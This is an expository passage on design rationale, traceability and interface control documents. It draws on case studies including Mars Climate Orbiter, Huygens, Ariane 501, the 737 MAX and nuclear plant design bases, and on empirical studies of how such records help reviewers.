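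Parnas and Clements compared this with mathematics. A mathematician often finds a first proof through a tortuous search, and the published version may look quite different, because readers want to know whether the theorem is true, not how it was found. Readers of software documentation, they argued, likewise want to understand the program, not "to relive" its discovery.

Their own example was a 1978 requirements document for the A-7E aircraft. Years later, testers were still using it to choose their tests, and engineers were using it to describe what they could and couldn't change. This is one case reported by people involved in the approach, so it shows that a tidy document can stay useful but not how often that happens. Bharadwaj (2003), in *How to Fake a Rational Design Process using the SCR Method*, proposed writing such documents in a formal notation so that software tools could help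 assess their quality.

Parnas and Clements made one exception to the tidying by recording every alternative they had rejected, including why they had considered it and why they had rejected it.

### History and justification

A history of a decision records what actually led to it. A checkable justification is an argument for the decision that a reviewer can test without knowing how anyone reached it. Parnas and Clements recommended justifications. MacLean and colleagues also meant QOC (Questions, Options, and Criteria) to be something designers construct alongside the design, not a record of the process.

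Suppose the underpass team first planned one large pump, then learned that delivery would take 14 months. A supplier had two 50-litre pumps in stock, so the team bought those. Someone noticed only afterwards that one pump could keep the road open if the other failed. The decision record above leaves out this history, but its argument may still be sound. A reviewer who has to approve the station can test the argument by checking the rainfall, the pumps' capacity and the shared power supply. Knowing that the team bought the pumps because they were in stock wouldn't help the reviewer judge whether the road will stay open.

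But the history matters when someone wants to change the design. If ordinary storms reach 55 litres per second, an engineer may ask why the pumps don't remove 60. The reason is that the supplier had only 50-litre pumps, which no longer matters. An engineer who has only the tidy record may suspect a technical reason, such as the width of a pipe, and either leave the pumps alone or spend weeks looking for a constraint that never existed.

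Reviewers also need the history when the team may have cited its evidence selectively. For example, a team might estimate the water from an ordinary storm with data from five rain gauges, get more than 50 litres per second from four of them, and cite only the fifth in the record. Each step of the written argument would be correct, and a reviewer who repeated the calculation would get the same result. But the four unfavourable estimates count against the favourable one, unlike failed attempts at a mathematical proof, which don't count against a proof that works. A reviewer who can't repeat all the work therefore needs to know what else the team tried. Investigators also need the history after an accident, to find out who knew what and when.

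If a team keeps only the tidy version, it loses the record of abandoned attempts, disagreements and outside pressures, along with any sign of how confident it was. A team that follows Parnas and Clements's policy will record rejected alternatives, but the policy doesn't cover discarded measurements or calculations. Parnas and Clements also told maintainers to rewrite the documents after a change "as if the change had been the original design", which keeps the current description consistent but removes the evidence that an earlier one existed.

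Under Nygard's rule, by contrast, a team that reverses a decision keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and refers to the replacement. Teams can combine the two approaches by keeping one up-to-date description of the design and a separate log that they only add to. The log would still not be a full history, since each entry may be a tidy account written after the decision.

No team can record every reason for a design. Fischer and colleagues point out that designers make some decisions without conscious reasoning and have to reconstruct the reasons later, and that a complete record would take too much time away from designing. An engineer's sincere account of a decision can therefore be partly a reconstruction, as can an AI system's. A reviewer can still test the argument in the account, but shouldn't treat it as evidence of what the designer considered at the time. Dated drafts, test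 results, purchase orders and messages are better evidence because people produced them during the work.

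## What do interface control documents let a reviewer check?

When different teams build two connected parts, they also need an interface control document to set out what passes between the parts, because neither a traceability matrix nor a design rationale does this.

Take the infusion pump again, and imagine that its maker buys the flow sensor from another company. The dose counter adds up the sensor's readings and stops the motor at the hourly limit. The two companies might agree on this:

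| Entry | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| Signal | Flow rate, from the sensor to the dose counter |
| Unit | Tenths of a millilitre per hour |
| Range | 0 to 10,000, meaning 0 to 1,000 millilitres per hour |
| Timing | One reading every 100 milliseconds |
| Format | A 16-bit whole number |
| Failure behaviour | The sensor sends 65,535 if it can't measure the flow, and the counter then stops the motor within 1 second |
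| Owners | A named engineer at each company |

Someone reviewing the sensor can now run a known flow through it and check that it outputs the right numbers, without knowing how the dose counter works. Another reviewer can test the counter by feeding it made-up readings, including 65,535, and timing how long the motor takes to stop. The two reviews can happen months apart, and neither reviewer needs the other company's drawings.

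A mistake in any of these entries can be serious, even though they look trivial. If the sensor sent whole millilitres while the counter expected tenths of a millilitre, the counter would record a flow of 100 millilitres per hour as 10. The patient could then get ten times the maximum dose before the motor stopped.

Engineers often start with an interface requirements document, which states what the connection must achieve. For example, the counter must receive readings often enough to stop the motor within 1% of the dose limit. The interface control document then records the solution, in this case ten readings a second in a certain format. In practice the two overlap. NASA's outline for an interface requirements document has headings for units, tolerances, conversions between measurement systems, message timing and error detection. Engineers who write the document must also state which document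 takes precedence in a conflict and who may approve changes.

Once both sides approve the document, it becomes a baseline, which nobody may change without formal approval. If the sensor company wants to send readings only every 200 milliseconds to save power, the pump company first works out how that would affect the dose count. A reviewer can ask which changes are still waiting for approval and which entries are still marked "to be determined". NASA suggests tracking the number of these entries and the share of interface documents approved as measures of a project's progress.

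### What separate reviews leave out

Both parts of the pump could pass their reviews and still be dangerous together. Suppose the watchdog timer restarts the pump's computer, which takes 3 seconds. During that time the sensor keeps sending readings and the motor keeps running, but nothing counts the fluid, even though both companies have done what they agreed to do. Similarly, in most of the spacecraft accidents Leveson compared, the components worked as specified but their combined behaviour was disastrous.

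So someone still has to test the connected parts together, under the conditions they will meet in use. Someone also has to check what each team delivers against the interface control document. The Mars Climate Orbiter teams had the right document but didn't hold the software to it. The document also has to be checked for important omissions, since the one for Huygens didn't allow for the conditions of the mission.

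### Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter was a weather satellite that NASA launched on 11 December 1998. Lockheed Martin built it and operated it from Denver, while JPL was responsible for navigation. The main account of its loss is NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array gradually built up momentum in the wheels, which the spacecraft had to remove by firing small thrusters. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of each push and put it in a file, which JPL's navigators used to work out where the spacecraft was heading.

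The size of a push is its impulse, force multiplied by time. The interface document for the file, called a Software Interface Specification, required newton-seconds. The software supplied pound-force seconds, and

1 pound-force second = 4.45 newton-seconds

An invented firing of exactly 1 pound-force second shows what happened next:

1. The file should contain the number 4.45, but it contains the number 1.
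2. The navigation software takes this to mean 1 newton-second, as the specification entitles it to.
3. It divides the impulse by the spacecraft's mass to get the change in speed. With the launch mass of 629 kilograms, the result is 1.6 millimetres per second.
4. The true change is 4.45 ÷ 629, or 7.1 millimetres per second.
5. The missing 5.5 millimetres per second would put the spacecraft about 47 kilometres from its predicted position after 100 days, ignoring gravity and later corrections.

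The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day so that the effect of the sunlight would cancel out. They later decided this was unnecessary, but the navigators never heard about the decision or its consequences.

On 15 September 1999, the spacecraft made its last planned course correction, which was supposed to bring it within 226 kilometres of Mars. Over the next week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. Engineers thought the spacecraft could survive an altitude no lower than 80 kilometres. On 23 September it passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and nobody heard from it again. Calculations with the corrected figures later gave an altitude of 57 kilometres.

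The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies on 27 September, and the wrong units came to light two days later.

A design review of the specification would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the software. According to NASA's board, the developers had not properly used the specification in writing or testing the software. The board saw no sign that anyone had tested it from end to end, and it wasn't clear that an independent team had checked it. A reviewer could have calculated the impulse of one firing by hand and compared it with the file. The two values would have differed by a factor of 4.45, which many engineers would recognise.

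The navigators who flew the mission had the most reason to ask about the file, but a different team had handled navigation during development. The flight navigators joined shortly before launch, so they missed the preliminary and critical design reviews and took no part in testing the ground software. They also assumed that the spacecraft was much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter with a symmetrical solar array.

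They had several more chances to catch the error during the flight. For the first four months, format errors made the files unusable, and the navigators estimated the effect of the firings themselves, using emails reporting when each one happened. They got readable files in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that the files underestimated the effect. But their tracking measured speed only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line, so the size of the error was hard to see. The team discussed the conflicting data by email and didn't use the project's formal procedure for reporting problems, which the board thought contributed to the problem being missed. Leveson points out that the team kept relying on the repaired files without checking them by hand or with another method.

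The spacecraft was independently calculating each speed change in the correct units and sending the results to Earth the whole time. The navigators didn't know this until long after launch.

NASA's board named the units error as the root cause but also listed eight contributing causes, including an understaffed navigation team and an emergency manoeuvre that staff discussed shortly before arrival but had not prepared. The units error doesn't fully explain the loss, because any of several ordinary checks could have caught it.

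Mars Polar Lander was still on its way to Mars, and the board advised auditing all data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin for that mission against the specifications. It also wanted the people who would use the ground software to sign off on it.

### Huygens

Huygens was a European probe that travelled to Saturn aboard NASA's Cassini spacecraft, launched in October 1997. It was to parachute onto Saturn's moon Titan. Its transmitter was too weak to reach Earth, so it was to send its data to a receiver on Cassini. The Italian company Alenia Spazio built the radio link.

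IEEE Spectrum's *How a Swedish engineer saved a once-in-a-lifetime mission to Titan* (2004) explains what was wrong with it. Cassini and the probe would approach each other at about 5.5 kilometres per second, so the Doppler effect would compress the radio signal, as it does the sound of an approaching siren. Alenia's engineers had allowed for the resulting rise in frequency. But the compression also shortens each piece of data, so the data arrive faster than the probe sends them.

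The relative increase is the approach speed divided by the speed of light:

5.5 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 18 millionths

Huygens sent 16,384 symbols (coded pieces of data) per second, so about 0.3 extra symbols would arrive every second. The receiver had to speed up its timing to match. If it couldn't, it would lose synchronization with the symbols every few seconds and corrupt the data.

Popken (2004), in *Model of Receiver Design Flaw*, traced the problem to one badly chosen setting, which made the receiver adjust its timing too weakly. The design had worked well in older radios that receive commands at up to 2,000 bits per second, but nobody rechecked it for the much higher rate on Huygens. Ground tests varied the radio frequency but not the symbol rate. The older radios let controllers change the setting in flight, but the designers had removed this feature, probably because they thought it added needless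 complexity.

A test revealed the flaw in February 2000, when Cassini was 430 million kilometres from Earth. Boris Smeds, an engineer at the European Space Agency (ESA), was helping to test the receiver by sending it a signal from California. The original plan was to send a plain radio wave with no data, which the receiver would have handled well. Smeds insisted on adding simulated data, and managers who saw no need for this eventually agreed because it was easy. The data came back scrambled. On the second day he removed the simulated Doppler shift, and reception improved.

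ESA's director general then convened an independent enquiry board, which presented its findings that December, according to ESA's *Huygens communications link enquiry board report* (2000). The journalist Furniss reported in Flight International that the board found no direct reference to Doppler shift in the original mission specifications. The issue had not come up in any ESA, NASA or independent review either. The board thought that if anyone on the receiver design team had asked how Doppler would affect the data stream, they would probably have discovered the problem in time.

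The Space Review's *How Huygens avoided disaster* quotes a more precise finding, that the specifications included a tolerance for the data rate but it was too narrow to cover the Doppler shift. A receiver could therefore meet its specification and still fail at Titan. To catch this, a reviewer had to calculate the arriving data rate from the planned flight path and compare it with the tolerance. The calculation takes one line, but the specification didn't call for it. The specification for the first Ariane 5's guidance system similarly omitted operating limits.

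Sources disagree on whether the engineers ever considered the effect. The Space Review reports that they understood it early on and then lost sight of it, while IEEE Spectrum reports that Alenia overlooked it. If they did understand it, writing the expected range of data rates into the interface document would have kept it visible to later reviewers.

Pérez-Ayúcar, Couzin and colleagues write in *Huygens Radio Link In-Flight Performance* that up to 80 to 90% of the data could have been lost. Nobody could change the receiver, so engineers rerouted Cassini to pass Titan at a much greater distance, moving mostly across the line to the probe instead of along it. They also warmed the probe for four hours before its descent, which brought its clock closer to the rate the receiver could follow. Huygens landed on 14 January 2005, and one of its two radio channels delivered all the data planned for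 the mission. An unrelated operating error caused the loss of the data on the other channel.

### When the maker keeps the design secret

NASA's reviewers had never seen the receiver's design. Robert Mitchell, who managed the Cassini programme at JPL, told The Space Review that Alenia regarded JPL as a competitor and treated the design as proprietary. Richard Horttor, a JPL telecommunications engineer, admitted that NASA probably could have insisted on seeing it if it had signed standard non-disclosure agreements. NASA hadn't thought this worth the effort, because its engineers had decades of experience designing for Doppler shift and didn't expect it to cause trouble.

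Horttor also said that his team would have spotted the problem "immediately" in a schematic. He may be right, but he said this years later, when he knew where to look. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because ESA's own reviews also missed the problem. SEBoK's *How Lack of Information Sharing Jeopardized the NASA/ESA Cassini/Huygens Mission to Saturn* emphasizes secrecy in its title, but the missing Doppler requirement seems at least as important. With that requirement, NASA could have asked Alenia what range of data rates the receiver could follow, and Alenia could have answered without revealing any circuits.

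NASA would still have needed a way to check the answer. A test can do that without revealing the equipment's internal design, as Smeds's test from Earth did. Before launch, though, a fully realistic test of the link would have meant taking some of the equipment apart and certifying the spacecraft again, and managers decided that the risk didn't justify the cost. Recommendations made afterwards included testing the whole link and settling all questions about access to proprietary data at the start of a project, when the customer can still make access a condition of the contract.

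## Have design reviews failed because the reasons were missing?

Some reviews have failed partly because the reviewers never saw the designers' reasons. In the best documented case, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, the designers had a reason and their partners had agreed to it, but the reason was hard to find and also wrong.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket took off on its first flight. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. ESA and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported six weeks later. This account follows the board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

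The rocket sensed its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. It carried two of these units so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which was north while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, in the rare case that the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, controllers could restart the countdown without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

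While it ran, the alignment software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and this is what followed:

1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias became too large for the integer format that the software was converting it to. The backup unit's computer registered an error and shut down.
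2. A twentieth of a second later, the active unit did the same for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which treated them as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.
5. The rocket turned sharply and the air tore it apart.

The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this type of error and found seven variables at risk. But the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, so they protected four of the variables and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. They justified this by saying that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the horizontal bias, this justification held on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

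Partners at several contractual levels had made this decision together. The source code didn't refer to the justification, and the project had so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured" from any outside reviewer. Lions thought nobody had intended this. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

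### Good records and a wrong assumption

In the preface to the same report, Lions praises the programme's documents for their "completeness and traceability", which makes it harder to cite Ariane 501 as an argument for better records.

The praise may be partly courtesy, but it could also be accurate. A reviewer tracing backward from the alignment software would have found a requirement for it, inherited from Ariane 4. The shutdown that led to the rocket's loss was also required, because the specification called for the processor to stop after any error. Nobody had made the Ariane 5 trajectory a requirement, so a traceability matrix would have had no empty row to show a reviewer that it was missing.

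Reading the justification might have helped a reviewer catch the error, mainly by prompting them to ask for missing data. To check the claim of a large margin, the reviewer needed the highest value that the horizontal bias could reach, which depends on how fast the rocket gains horizontal speed and how long the alignment software runs. The justification probably contained no figure to check, since the board found that the designers had not analysed or fully understood which values the variable might take after lift-off. A reviewer who used Ariane 4's trajectory would have confirmed the claim, and one with no trajectory could only have asked for it. A sceptical reviewer might well have asked, and the answer could have saved the rocket, but a reviewer in a hurry could have read "large margin" and moved on.

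The reason for running the alignment software after lift-off might have been more useful. A reviewer who knew that the software kept running in case a countdown was interrupted, and who knew Ariane 5's launch sequence, could have seen without trajectory data that this no longer served a purpose. However, the project apparently kept the function deliberately, and Lions presumes that people thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. A reviewer would have had to persuade them otherwise, and nobody in the actual reviews realised what the function might do in flight.

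A test could have caught the fault without anyone reading a justification. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted flight. The project team had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole system, but decided in 1992 to use software substitutes instead. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. This is strong evidence that a realistic test would have caught the fault. Nobody can check in the same way whether a better-informed reviewer would have caught it, because the reviews can't be rerun.

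The board made 14 recommendations. It called for a separate review of each piece of equipment that contains software, with every restriction on the equipment's use made explicit to the reviewers (Recommendation 4). It also called for people from outside the project to review specifications, code and justification documents, and to "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made" (Recommendation 9). Finally, it recommended giving justification documents the same attention as code and improving how the two are kept consistent (Recommendation 12).

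These would have made the justification easier to find and to challenge. Recommendation 10 addresses the missing trajectory separately, by putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also includes an instruction to identify all the implicit assumptions in the code and its justifications about values coming from the equipment, and to check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. That check would have worked for Ariane 501 only if somebody had first written the restrictions down, and the unit's specification didn't contain them.

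### What regulators knew about the 737 MAX

When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls, it received the relevant information in pieces, and some of it was out of date. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. The FAA then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. JATR reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

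Much of the review concerns MCAS, software that automatically moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing introduced it on the MAX mainly to meet the rules on high-speed handling. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch its nose up near a stall. This change made MCAS much more aggressive.

Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing didn't revise the assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

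The FAA knew that MCAS existed. But many of the certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them, and information about it went to groups that were not in contact with each other. JATR concluded that the FAA's engineers could not have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used or how much authority it had over the stabilizer. The hazard analysis arrived too late to influence the design, and only as a summary. The details, including important assumptions, were in internal "coordination sheets", which Boeing kept apart from its requirements database. JATR found no obvious procedure for checking that the assumptions were still true.

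Information about MCAS also disappeared from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of the function.

The rules for modified aircraft left another gap. Manufacturers had to assess only each change and the areas it affected. Both crashes appear to have involved MCAS and the sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The sensors affected MCAS, but they fell outside the assessment because MCAS didn't affect them and they were the same as on the previous 737. JATR recommended that assessments also include whatever affects a change. Engineers would then have to follow the trace links leading into a new function as well as those leading out.

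One of Boeing's assumptions did have a source that a reviewer could have traced. The company assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moves the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, which gives

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

and pilots should have been able to cope with that. The 4 seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often assumes 1 second to recognise a failure and 3 to react. A reviewer who traced the figure that far would have reached an official document and might have been satisfied. JATR looked for the research behind the guidance and found none. The 3-second figure goes back decades, to a time when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. It also suits test pilots, who know which failure is coming, better than airline pilots, who don't. A NASA study of airline pilots found substantially longer times even for events that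 they expected.

Complete information might have changed the outcome. JATR believes that if the FAA's technical staff had been fully aware of the details of MCAS, they would likely have required a special analysis of it. JATR also thinks this analysis would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface with which pilots raise and lower the nose. JATR's members were experienced, but they made these judgements after two crashes, when they already knew where to look.

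The FAA was also short of reviewers. The part of Boeing that approved designs on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. So even if there had been a single, clear description of MCAS, the FAA might not have read it.

### Nuclear plants that lost their design bases

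In the American nuclear industry, inspectors have found missing reasons in plants that had not had an accident. A plant's design basis sets out the function each part must perform and the values or limits that the designers worked to. In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that plant owners had often failed to maintain this information and had modified their plants without a firm understanding of the safety margins. Imbro (1991), in *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs*, describes several examples from 1985 and 1986:

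- At Turkey Point, operators' procedures and training assumed that a backup nitrogen supply would keep certain cooling-water valves working for 15 to 20 minutes. Nobody had tested this. When someone did, the supply was enough for 6 to 7 minutes.
- At Fort Calhoun, the owner disconnected 2 of the 60 cells in a safety battery. It judged the remaining 58 sufficient from a 1979 estimate of the load, which nobody had updated for equipment added since.
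- At Arkansas Nuclear One, the NRC had approved a design with check valves, which let steam flow only one way. The owner left them out for operational reasons without considering their safety function. One electrical failure combined with a broken steam line could then have emptied both steam generators at once.

Of these cases, Arkansas is the closest to a failure caused by a neglected reason, because the owner removed a part without taking its purpose into account. At Turkey Point, the assumption was in use every day but was wrong.

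In 1989 the NRC surveyed six plant owners and a reactor supplier to find out how they were rebuilding their design bases. The owners had recovered thousands of documents from reactor suppliers and engineering firms, but they couldn't connect some of the calculations to a particular system or tell whether they had the latest version. Most owners of early plants saw no need to collect these documents when the plants were licensed. None of the six was vigorously tracking the combined effect of many small changes, each too minor to justify redoing a calculation. The International Atomic Energy Agency also attributes the loss of design bases to poor control of changes.

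Imbro didn't think owners had to recreate every missing document. If engineers reanalyse a large enough sample of pipe supports and find adequate margins, they can leave the calculations for the other supports until someone wants to modify one. Test results can also sometimes replace a lost calculation. The documents to restore first are those that justify the plant's safety limits and those that staff need to respond quickly in an emergency.

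The Millstone plant in Connecticut became the best-known case. The NRC discovered that refuelling practices at Unit 1 didn't match what the owner had told it. According to *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997), the owner found errors and omissions in the plant's safety analysis report, one of its main licensing documents. It also found that the procedure for updating the safety analysis report would not have kept it accurate even if staff had followed the procedure precisely. The NRC also had difficulty retrieving licensing information, which weakened its ability to check compliance independently. After similar findings at two other plants, the NRC wrote to every nuclear power company in the country to ask how they made sure their plants matched their design bases.

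All three Millstone units were shut down for a long time. Before the NRC would consider letting Unit 3 restart, the owner had to re-establish the design bases of 88 systems and have an independent contractor check the work. The contractor reviewed 15 of the systems in detail and parts of others. Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, puts this check at about 160,000 engineering-hours, or roughly 80 years of full-time work for one person. By late May 1998 the contractor had found nothing that would have stopped a safety system from working, but it had found 18 less serious departures from the design or licensing basis and 580 minor errors, such as calculation slips that didn't change the result.

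The contractor's figures describe what was left after the owner had searched for problems and corrected them, so they don't show that poor records seldom conceal serious faults. They do give an idea of how much it takes to restore a regulator's confidence once the records have become unreliable.

### Confusion in code reviews

Software developers review each other's work far more often than engineers review rockets, so their experience offers evidence about ordinary reviews that don't end in an inquiry. In a typical code review, colleagues examine a programmer's proposed change before it becomes part of the shared code. *Confusion in Code Reviews* (2019), by Ebert, Castor and colleagues, studied what confuses people in these reviews. It drew on 54 responses from three rounds of a survey and 307 Android code review comments that researchers had already labelled as confused.

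They sorted the answers and comments by topic and found 30 reasons for confusion. One of the three most frequent was missing rationale, where the reviewer can't tell why the author made the change. The others were discussions of qualities such as readability and speed, and unfamiliarity with the existing code. Developers reported that confusion delayed decisions, lengthened discussions and made reviews worse. Some approved changes without understanding them. Occasionally the discussion caused by confusion led to a better solution.

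The researchers later asked 62 developers how often they encountered each reason. Missing rationale was again among the most common, along with long or complex changes, poorly organised work, changes that depend on one another and a lack of documentation. Recording the rationale would solve only part of the problem, since a reviewer can know why someone made a change and still struggle to follow it.

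The samples are small and may not be typical. In the first round, Ebert and colleagues sent 4,645 emails, of which 880 bounced, and received valid responses to 0.45% of those delivered, or 17 in total. They recruited the other respondents through social media. The study also relied on developers' own accounts of the effects of confusion. Nobody counted the defects that confused reviewers missed or compared that number with the number other reviewers missed.

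Even a perfect survey of confusion would miss cases like Ariane 501, because there is no sign that the horizontal bias variable confused anyone. The people who agreed to leave it unprotected had a reason they found convincing.

### How far the inquiries can be trusted

Inquiries are good at explaining how a particular fault got through. The Ariane board had the two recovered units, the code and a simulation that reproduced the failure, so there is little doubt about the technical cause. But inquiries examine only projects that failed, so they are a much poorer guide to how often missing reasons cause failures.

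Suppose that 1,000 projects turn out as follows:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons missing | 8 | 792 | 1% |
| Reasons recorded | 2 | 198 | 1% |

In this example the records made no difference, because most of the successful projects lacked them too. Investigators who studied all ten failures but none of the successes would find reasons missing in eight of the failures, and might wrongly blame the missing reasons.

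The nuclear inspections come closest to giving a rate, since the inspectors visited working plants. They found gaps in the design basis at many of them, which suggests that a plant can run for years with a poor design basis and no accident. But the inspectors concentrated on systems the owners had modified, where lost information was most likely to matter, so their findings don't give a rate for plants in general either.

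Hindsight makes the missing justification look more important than it would have looked at the time. The Ariane investigators knew that the horizontal bias had caused the failure, so they looked for its justification. A reviewer before the flight would have seen that justification among a great many others, most of them sound. The reviewer might also have failed to ask the right question, as several groups of partners did when they discussed the matter.

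The same bias in the evidence can hide the value of good records. Lions notes that the Ariane 5 reviews dealt successfully with "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures. Reviewers may have caught some of these because a designer had written down a reason that turned out to be wrong, but inquiries are held after failures, so they rarely examine how a problem was caught in time.

The failures also differ too much to have a single remedy. Mars Polar Lander's requirement lacked its reason. The developers of Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software had a correct specification but didn't follow it, and the Huygens specifications left out the effect of Doppler shift on the data rate. Better records of reasons might have helped with Polar Lander but would probably have done little for Climate Orbiter. To find out how much such records improve reviews, researchers would have to give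 the same design to two similar groups of reviewers, include the reasons for only one group, and count the faults each group finds.

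## How much do these records help, and why are they so often incomplete?

Experiments have compared people who were given these records with people who weren't, but most participants were changing a system rather than reviewing one. There is fairly good evidence that trace links help. The evidence for recorded reasons is more mixed and comes from smaller studies.

### Changing software with and without trace links

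Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, asked 71 people to redo real maintenance tasks on two programs, a project planner called GanttProject and a healthcare application called iTrust. The participants had trace links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper, so that the results would depend more on how well they solved the problem than on how well they could program.

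People with traceability links worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions than people without them. The second figure is relative, so if people solved four tasks in ten without links, they would solve six in ten with them.

According to a summary by itemis, a software vendor, the links appeared in a window beside the code, and clicking one opened the file it led to and highlighted the relevant lines. The researchers accepted any solution that fixed the fault, even if the original developers had fixed it differently.

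The links probably helped mainly by saving people from searching for the right code. Reviewers have to find that code too, so they should get some of the same benefit. But they then have to judge whether the code is good enough, and a link doesn't help with that, as the infusion pump's slow alarm showed.

The participants also didn't have to create the links themselves. Without links, a task took an average of 889 seconds, or about 15 minutes, and the links saved three or four minutes of that. If someone needs ten minutes to create a link and keep it up to date, it has to help with about three tasks before it saves any time overall. This estimate leaves out the extra correct solutions, which could easily be worth more than the time saved.

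*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) describes a follow-up study with Patrick Rempel on medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each software component, they measured how well the existing links supported a development activity and compared this with the number of defects. Mäder concludes that traceability significantly affects the defect rate. The study doesn't establish that, because nobody assigned the links at random. A careful team may keep good links and also write good code, even if the links have no effect on defects. The experiment with 71 people doesn't have this problem, but it covered only short tasks on paper.

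### Looking up the reasons

In a 1996 study, Karsenty gave designers documents that recorded the reasons for decisions in a mechanical design they were reusing. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (Sutcliffe and Ryan, 1997) reports that the designers found answers there to 41% of their questions, such as why the original team had made a decision and what alternatives it had. The remaining 59% included questions about interfaces and how the device carried out its functions. The recorded reasons were therefore useful, but they couldn't replace a good description of the design.

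An older study gives a rough idea of how engineers manage without any recorded reasons, which helps in judging whether 41% is a lot. Kuffner and Ullman (1990) asked three professional mechanical engineers to modify finished designs. Two worked on a machine that dips aluminium plates in a chemical bath, and one on a plastic case for three small batteries. They had the complete drawings and specifications, and an examiner who knew the design sat with them to answer questions.

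The engineers asked or guessed about something 372 times. The drawings and specifications settled only 46 of these points, about one in eight. The examiner settled 158, and the other 168 remained unresolved. These results are only loosely comparable with Karsenty's, because the designs differed and Kuffner and Ullman counted guesses as well as questions. Still, they suggest that standard engineering documents leave out much of what engineers want to know.

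Of the 154 guesses the engineers were able to check, 39 were wrong. The error rate among the unchecked guesses could be lower, because people may be more likely to check a guess they already doubt. Wrong guesses are still a worry for anyone who reviews designs from drawings alone, because a reviewer may approve a design without noticing that they have misunderstood a part's purpose.

Only one controlled experiment considered here tested whether recorded reasons help. Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell (2000) asked 17 people from industry and universities to work out what a change to a system would affect. Some had a document giving the reasons for the system's architecture. The document made people faster and more accurate on one of the two systems, but the results for the other were inconclusive.

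Conklin and Burgess Yakemovic (1991) also described an industrial trial in which a software team recorded its issues, positions and arguments during a real project. Moving the record into a new tool later required rereading it, which exposed several design errors. The team estimated that catching them saved more than the work had cost. This is encouraging, because rereading arguments and finding errors is close to what a reviewer does, but the trial involved one team and no comparison group, and the saving was an estimate. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (2005), which Conklin co-wrote with Buckingham Shum, Selvin and others, reports only "limited success" in an early industrial case study.

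### How often do readers ask why?

Recording reasons is a waste of time if nobody wants them. Herbsleb and Kuwana (1993) analysed the questions asked in software design meetings and found that designers seldom asked about reasons. Garcia, Howard and Stefik found nearly the opposite in *Improving Design and Documentation by Using Partially Automated Synthesis*. They studied designers of heating and ventilation systems and people who use the design documents, and found that readers often looked for reasons and often didn't find them.

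Part of their evidence comes from real design reviews. The owner of a planned building often hires an experienced mechanical engineer to check the design, who sends the designer written questions on a review sheet. The counts from these sheets are surprisingly similar to Herbsleb and Kuwana's finding. Of 55 questions about the form of the system, 43 asked for clarification and only 5 asked for justification. The other 7 challenged the design, for example by suggesting that scattered fan rooms would be hard to maintain.

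Some of the disagreement is about what counts as asking for a reason. Garcia and colleagues included "how" questions as well as "why" questions. On one sheet, the reviewer asked how the design dealt with the difference in air pressure between laboratories and corridors. The designer described the controls and added that pressure sensors would be less reliable because the differences were so small. A count of "why" questions would miss this exchange, even though the answer explained why the designer had rejected an alternative.

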